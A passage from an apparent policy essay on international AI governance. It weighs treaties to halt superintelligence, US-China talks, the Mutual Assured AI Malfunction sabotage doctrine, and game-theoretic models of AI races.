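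Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members would get security and could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to follow if the United States and China lead. Their expectation seems plausible for now because few companies can make advanced chips, but a country that learned to make its own would face much less pressure to join.

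The nuclear precedent is mixed. Almost every state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has lived with these exceptions because one more nuclear state does not by itself destroy the others. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could do so, a halt would need a better record than nuclear non-proliferation has.

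The MIRI team also points to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and to the Biological Weapons Convention. It admits that neither the chemicals nor the weapons offered short-term benefits comparable to AI's. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a warning, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining.

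### Bargains that ask for less

A full halt offers most countries little except safety. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers more to states without nuclear weapons. They promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can get help with it. An AI agreement could make a similar exchange, giving countries that do not build frontier systems access to medical research, education and other services from countries that do.

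An offer to share AI technology with countries that give up their own programmes would probably attract a middle-sized country with little chance of building superintelligence. It would appeal much less to China, which can build advanced models itself and is unlikely to accept a position like that of a state without nuclear weapons. Sharing technology can also spread the danger. India used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada for its first nuclear test, in 1974. An AI supplier could reduce this risk by keeping the model itself and letting others use it over the internet. But the supplier could then cut them off at any time, and the MIRI team asks what recourse they would have. Before giving up its own programme, a country might want a guaranteed share of the computing power, located on its own territory.

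*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses one such bargain, Chips for Peace, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe. As the MIRI team describes it, the United States and China would watch each other's projects closely enough to know that neither was building superintelligence in secret. They could then raise capabilities slowly and perhaps eventually reach superintelligence. Both governments would give up less than under a halt, so they might find it easier to sign. The team objects that nobody can yet tell an aligned system from a misaligned one, so inspectors could not enforce a rule that allowed only safe progress. The objection would be much weaker if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

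An agreement could also cover only the preparation for a pause. Anthropic moved towards this in June 2026 by calling for a verifiable option to pause. It offered to stop only if its frontier competitors did the same, so its offer was a proposal among companies, whereas an Off Switch would give the power to states. Companies and governments need each other to some extent, because companies cannot inspect one another's data centres without permission, and governments would need the companies' technical knowledge to know what to inspect.

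The American government does not seem ready to trade technology for restraint. After the November summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such controls could help enforce a halt by limiting what China can build, but they also remove one of the most valuable things the United States could offer China in exchange for agreeing to one.

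### How far governments have gone

Public support for a halt has advanced further than diplomacy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, signed it. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured the fast, unregulated development then under way.

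The poll shows that the idea of a ban is popular, but respondents did not have to weigh it against specific drawbacks, such as inspections by Chinese officials or the loss of a lead over China. The 64% also combines people who would allow superintelligence once it was safe with people who would never allow it, and the two groups might disagree about when a halt should end. Some politicians now go as far as the statement does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

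The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held their first dialogue on AI within a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next meeting is due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

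The US-China channel for AI incidents was little more than an intention. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be one likely trigger. He says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

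On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help a later treaty, since inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what a test result means.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent counted an understanding on military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.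 Rediff quotes a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific.

The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still concerns how armies use AI, and neither country has promised to limit what its developers build. Bessent himself separated the two subjects, saying of the AI race in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

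Trump's position leaves some room for a modest agreement. Frudd quotes him as saying after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. But VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would surely include a treaty with international inspectors. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. This gives its government a reason to keep going and makes American officials reluctant to give up their lead.

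A treaty banning superintelligence could run into trouble over the word itself. Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry respects the American wording, without saying that China will adopt it. If superintelligence means all AI, the treaty would also ban chatbots and spam filters. Numerical limits on training, such as those in the MIRI draft, would avoid the problem.

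The White House accord of 29 September does little to bring about a halt. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies promised outside audits, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

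The signatories did promise to meet regularly to develop common standards, which the government might later put into law. If audits became compulsory and comparable, they could give American officials some of the knowledge they would need for an Off Switch. Nvidia's signature may also help, because a treaty could hardly track AI chips without the cooperation of the company that designs most of them. But the accord covers only American companies, and promises China cannot check would give it no reason to stop.

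### Power, benefits and the way out

A halt would give a few governments extraordinary control. They would know where all the important AI chips were, decide who could use them and watch the researchers who understood them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse these powers, and they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. They add that superintelligence could concentrate power much more, because without a halt it might be controlled by between one and ten people.

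This argument is good against racing but weaker against pacing, which would give governments some power over developers without a worldwide search for chips. A council of only the United States and China would also give them a say over technology in every other country, while their own companies kept the best existing models. Smaller states would have reason to demand seats, and adding them would make the council slower but harder for either power to abuse.

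The lost benefits depend heavily on how long the halt lasts. Suppose again that AI would bring equal benefits each year for a century unless a catastrophe ended them, and that a halt postponed all of them. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, going ahead would bring 90 years of benefits on average. A five-year halt would be better if it cut the risk to about 5% or less. A 20-year halt would leave at most 80 years of benefits, so it would be worse than going ahead even if it removed the risk completely.

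The team's claim that a 10% risk justifies a very long halt therefore has to rest on more than the benefits of the next hundred years. It could rest on the deaths that a catastrophe would cause, or on benefits in the more distant future. If the benefits lasted a thousand years, a 20-year halt would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from 10% to about 8%. The calculation also overstates the benefits lost to a halt, because people could keep using today's models and develop specialised ones, for example in medicine. Even so, someone who cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably accept a five-year halt and reject a 20-year one.

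Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last for decades in case alignment proves very hard. Many developers hope that AI will do the necessary alignment research much sooner. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at this research, and that systems that are good enough may be too dangerous to use.

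The draft suggests several conditions for ending the halt: a field of alignment research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide supervision. It gives no measurable test for any of them. Pachocki's proposed ceiling has a similar gap, but he wants developers to agree on a concrete milestone before they stop. A treaty could similarly specify a small first increase in the training limit and the evidence that would justify it.

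Without such a rule, the end of the halt would depend on politics. A country that expected to win a renewed race would want to resume early, and its rival would want to wait. Requiring both to consent would let either prolong the halt indefinitely, while allowing either to leave would force the other to stay ready to race again at short notice. The draft lets countries keep their chips, which makes a quick return to racing easier. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could delay a new race by a decade or more, but governments would lose many of the present uses of AI that the draft tries to preserve.

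Changes of government would add to this uncertainty. The research agenda says that a halt must be stronger than the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left three years later under a new president. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the danger of letting it continue against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

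## Restraint enforced by the threat of sabotage

A treaty restrains only the governments that sign it and stay in it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would disable a rival's AI project before letting the rival use it to gain permanent dominance. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance through AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

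The proposal is partly a prediction and partly advice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says that mutual sabotage may be the default outcome if sabotage is easy enough. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the temptation to sabotage will exist whatever anyone recommends, and that governments can make it less dangerous by agreeing on how to handle it.

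### From espionage to attack

Intelligence services first watch a rival's AI projects, and each government tells the other which activities it would not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion" (level 3 of the capability ladder), fully autonomous AI research in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation.

If a rival crosses the line, the response escalates in steps, from espionage and covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Broader hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, are the last resort. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. The proposal also calls for data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians.

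If the threat works, both countries keep developing AI but stop short of recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to last for some years, until states can move to agreements with proper inspections. They think governments will accept inspections only for a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage could provide one.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, because by then it may be too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on the constant threat of a first strike. Sabotage also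 has to be based on a forecast, while a government that relies on retaliation can wait until it is sure that it has been attacked.

### What a failed race costs

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player gets 5 by racing alone and 3 if both pause. Suppose the other player can sabotage a lone racer's project and stop it with probability *s*. If a stopped racer gets 0, racing is worth 5(1 − *s*) on average, so pausing is better once *s* is above 40%. But if a stopped racer still gets the 3 it would have had by pausing, racing is worth 5(1 − *s*) + 3*s*, which is more than 3 unless the sabotage is certain to succeed.

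Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise essentially this objection. A state loses its project whether it stops or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains the difficulty using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its attempt will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes the state worse off even if the attempt succeeds. MIRI thinks sabotage can only delay a project, which is too little to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. MAIM would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and this is much more likely to lead to war.

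Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose methods that alarm its rivals less than recursion does. If it protected its sites and refused to negotiate, other governments would at least know what it intended. In the game, these costs reduce the value of a failed race to below 3, but nobody knows by how much.

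Threatening sabotage sustains restraint more easily in a trust dilemma, where neither side wants to race alone. A state that pauses only needs reassurance that it could still interfere if the other side cheated, so the threat doesn't have to make racing unattractive.

### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government can see nuclear missiles coming and usually knows who launched them. AI development gives no such clear signal, because a rival can automate its research a little at a time, and no single step seems to justify an attack. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, grew without any event that another country could have treated as a launch. Even METR, with access to the company's internal data, could not be sure whether progress had doubled, and a foreign intelligence service would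 normally have much less information.

Observers can spot the largest data centres by their size and the heat they give off, but they cannot see progress in algorithms this way. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much as chips and buildings. DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in two American administrations. Observers can also see a threat where there is none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack. Spying can raise tensions too, because a spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to copy its work.

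The proposal would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because the threat works only if a state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and the state may need inspections to tell. To avoid this problem, MIRI considers threatening targets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, but other governments would regard that as blackmail.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that a line can be useful without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their lines over time by talking to each other. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* reports that Hendrycks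 and Schmidt wanted the United States to begin by stating its position on destabilizing foreign projects. But published accounts of the November summit between Trump and Xi mention no line of this kind.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes each misreading more harmful.

### What an attack could destroy

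The argument that sabotage would work rests on how exposed AI projects are. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI doubts that any of this would stop a project for good. Developers monitor models closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Chips of different makes, run by different organisations, would be harder to destroy in one attack, and their owners could turn off the power once they saw it spreading. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players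 representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing, though more slowly. These games reflect what their designers and players believed, so they are weak evidence about a real attack.

Missiles could do more lasting damage, but Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training over many locations, build underground, or move their work after an attack.

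Sabotage that only delays a project has to be repeated to keep slowing it. If an attack every six months destroys three months of work, the project advances at half its normal speed. The same attacks achieve less once AI accelerates research. At ten times the earlier pace, developers could redo those three months of work in about nine days. Destroying the hardware would set them back further, because faster research does not immediately replace chips.

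Stealing a rival's leading model would be a gentler way to limit its advantage. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would help a state that fears domination, but it would make matters worse for one that fears losing control of AI, because two governments would then have the dangerous model.

MAIM therefore depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, while many other plans depend on protecting them. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks, and promise not to strike China's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over limits on the pace of AI. Even pacing depends on protecting models from theft, which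 would also make them harder to sabotage.

### Whether sabotage would start a war

A government must also be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid raises the same problem, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, a similar threat could protect data centres from sabotage.

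Whether to attack depends on several uncertain estimates. Suppose China thinks an attack has a 50% chance of stopping an American project and a 20% chance of starting a major war, and considers such a war as bad as American dominance. It should then attack only if it thinks the project is more than 40% likely to bring dominance. If better protection cuts the attack's chance of success to 25%, that threshold rises to 80%. If a state attacked at 50% confidence, about half the projects it hit would not have brought dominance, even if its estimates were accurate.

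Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article gives a reason to doubt this. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles the victim would use to retaliate, but sabotaging a rival's AI project doesn't generally stop that rival from sabotaging yours. Each side therefore has less reason to attack first than in a nuclear crisis, though it is still under pressure to attack before the other's project succeeds.

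Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it will not give way. The United States could try this against MAIM with a strategy Wildeford and Delaney describe, in which it would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines.

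*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states unable to carry out cyberattacks or sabotage may see few alternatives to nuclear threats when a rival approaches decisive power. Hendrycks and Khoja worry similarly about Russia, whose AI programme is weak. But an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, as *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges, and deterrence that slows AI development would at least leave more time for safety research. MAIM looks much better compared with such a race than with an agreement that both sides keep.

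### How much time there is to act

A state that relies on sabotage must detect the dangerous project, decide to attack it and do enough damage before the rival gains decisive power. Suppose this takes four months. If a year passes between the start of recursion and decisive power, the state has eight months to spare. If only three months pass, it must begin at least a month before recursion starts, when the rival has not yet crossed the agreed line.

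| Level | Reason to attack | Prospect of stopping the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI assists researchers | Weak, since rivals can keep up | Good, but few would believe a threat of war over research assistants |
| 2: AI does most research under human direction | Growing, as the next level comes into view | Fairly good while the work depends on large, visible sites |
| 3: AI builds its successors | Very strong | Good only if decisive power is still months away |
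| 4: AI gives its holder decisive power | Too late | None, because the holder can defeat any attacker |

The threat is most credible late in level 2 and, if progress is not too fast, early in level 3. If AI moves quickly from level 2 to level 4, most of that period disappears and a modest lead becomes a large one. If a country is six months ahead and its research becomes ten times as fast, it makes five years of progress at the old pace in those six months. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, stresses that this gap, rather than the date on which America reaches some threshold, is what could disempower China.

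Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between recursion and superintelligence. Arnold and MIRI think the transition could happen too quickly for a rival to respond. Mazarr instead expects a long series of uneven steps in which scientific discoveries still need years of testing and manufacture, so he sees little reason to attack. MAIM works best when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to intervene.

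Recent evidence makes the slow view harder to rely on. In November, Christiano (2026) predicted in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI would improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. He used to head safety at the American government's main AI agency. Gaining decisive power could still take longer, since data centres and weapons take time to build even when research is fast. But his forecast suggests that governments have little time left to agree on red lines and learn how to detect violations.

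MIRI's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier development requires. These are easier to detect than recursion, and an attack would come long before anyone had decisive power. Drawing the line this early would also delay many of AI's benefits. American companies might already have crossed it, since they have the computing power to work at the edge of level 2. China would then have to demand that the United States give up data centres it already uses, which is much harder than deterring it from building new ones.

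## Does self-interest favour racing or pausing?

A government needs to threaten sabotage only if its rival would otherwise choose to race. The basic games described earlier show how that choice depends on the payoffs, but they assume the payoffs. More detailed models calculate the payoffs from quantities that people could at least try to estimate, such as the size of a lead, the time a developer saves by skipping safety work, and the harm from losing control of AI. In some of these models, racing looks almost unavoidable, while in others a selfish state would pause.

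### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

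A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its *enmity* towards that team. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but its AI is also a little more likely to fail if it does. The gain and the loss balance when

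safety level = μ / (enmity × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take more risks when they dislike each other, when there are many of them, and when capability counts for little compared with cutting corners (a low μ). The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1 they give the following risks of disaster.

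| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The pattern in these results is more useful than the numbers, which are not forecasts because teams in the model can cut safety until a disaster is certain. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader with a close and hated rival takes very few precautions. If capability matters twice as much as cutting safety (μ = 2), the risk of disaster between two complete enemies is zero when neither knows either team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows both.

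Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. Polborn (2025) disagrees more generally in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, which models players competing through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player still determines which levels of activity can last. So it isn't clear that a race between five companies is worse than a race between two, though one very careless entrant is bad in either case.

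Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory. This leaves out the main reason a selfish state might have to stop, which is that it fears extinction more than defeat.

### When it helps to know a rival's progress

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They consider two states, and

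chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m × (A's score − B's score)</sup>).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 88% of the time when m is 20. As m rises towards infinity, the model becomes the earlier one.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that can see each other's progress compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they find they are close. In a simulation with strong enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. Kreps's argument that openness stabilises a race therefore seems right for an early race full of uncertainty, but openness could make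 both countries hurry when they are nearly level and close to the finish.

The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States could not see the real numbers, so it built quickly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper uses Sputnik as its example of openness between close rivals. The Soviet launch in October 1957 was public, and the United States, which had not been rushing its own programme, launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the paper has only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so they illustrate the argument without really testing it. Also, the main danger of the missile race was war, whereas the model is about accidents.

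Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider the case where the loser can also cause a disaster. This applies to AI because a developer in second place also trains and tests dangerous systems. Each side now benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. If two complete enemies know nothing about their capabilities and the loser's safety comes to count as much as the winner's, both halve their safety level, unless they would otherwise have been more cautious than they needed to be. A state that minds disasters less also makes its rival less careful. A democracy racing an autocracy takes more risks than it would against another democracy.

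### Income before the finish

Teams in these models choose how careful to be but always take part in the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, gives two countries a simpler choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country or the other is certain to build artificial general intelligence. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added danger.

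The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning. A country that accelerates against a slower rival then gains an expected 16. If accelerating also brings a shared loss of 10, both countries accelerate. If the shared loss is 30, which could represent a 10% chance of losing 300, the game is a trust dilemma instead.

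In this model, a country never does best by holding back while its rival races, however large the harm. The model assumes that one racer is enough to bring the full harm on both countries, so a second country that races adds no harm and improves its own chance of winning. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because if the careful country might still win, its care should reduce the danger somewhat.

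The study also adds the income that countries earn from AI while the race is still going on. Suppose each country picks a pace and keeps to it. In each round, artificial general intelligence fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries collect interim returns. Mutual restraint is then stable if

(1 − p)/p × [gain from accelerating alone − shared cost] < interim return from mutual restraint − interim return from accelerating alone.

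In the example with a gain of 16 and a cost of 30, if artificial general intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, a country keeps to the baseline unless accelerating alone would earn it more than 14 extra per round. If the chance is only 10%, an extra 1.6 is enough to make it accelerate. Countries that think artificial general intelligence is far off therefore care more about present income. According to the study, this helps restraint if the careful pace earns more in the meantime. At present, accelerating seems more likely to earn more, since better models sell well, although an accident caused by haste could drive customers away. A government can therefore fear the final catastrophe enough to hold back at the end, yet still accelerate for years before that because of the income.

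Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until both recognise the danger and can coordinate. Root (2026) is even more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Sabotage is then another way to compete rather than a threat that restrains both sides.

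### A selfish reason to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that pure self-interest could lead states to pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its model is still the most useful of these because it allows losing control of AI to be much worse than losing the race, and shows exactly when the fear of losing control is strong enough to make a self-interested state pause.

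Two states, a leader and a follower, each decide whether to race or pause. The model has five inputs:

- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- σ is the amount of luck in the race. It works like the reciprocal of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10.
- W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1 the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0 it does as well as the winner.
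- C is the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- s is the safety of racing. The paper uses 0.85, so a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A winner that paused has none.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>).

A state that races while the other pauses gains as much speed as it gives up in safety. The paper measures this advantage with the *racing boost*, B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e<sup>B</sup>. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the boost is 1.5, so if the two states are level, the one that races alone wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

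A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C],

where s is now the state's own safety level and r is its rival's, each being 1 for a state that pauses. The same C appears in both brackets because a catastrophe harms both states, whoever causes it. If the states are level and W is 1, the payoffs to each are as follows.

| Cost of catastrophe C | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
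|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always best |

When C is 10, a state is slightly better off pausing even if its rival races. It gives up most of its chance of winning, but any win would be safe. A catastrophe would be so bad that this small reduction in risk is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

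A state switches between pausing and racing at the value of C where the two payoffs are equal. There are four such thresholds. In their formulas, s is again 0.85, and P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| State | What its rival does | The state pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Leader | Races | sW/(1 − s) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
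| Follower | Pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × P − 1 |
| Follower | Races | sW/(1 − s) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × P − 1 |

Before the final subtraction of 1, each threshold is proportional to the state's chance of losing a fair race. A state that would probably win anyway gains little from extra speed, so a moderate fear of catastrophe is enough to make it pause. A state that would probably lose gains much more by racing, so it would pause only if it feared catastrophe much more.

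When the two rivals are level, P is 0.5 and the same thresholds apply to both. Mutual pausing is stable if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is each side's best choice whatever its rival does.

### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W = 1, the thresholds put the worlds at these values of C.

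| Lead Δ | Luck σ | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | below 0.7 | none | 0.7 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |

A lead of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 that a racer gains by cutting safety, and it gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both sides race or both pause. If C is 2, pausing is in the leader's interest whatever the follower does, and racing is in the follower's interest whatever the leader does. When the leader pauses and the follower races, the leader still wins 62% of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

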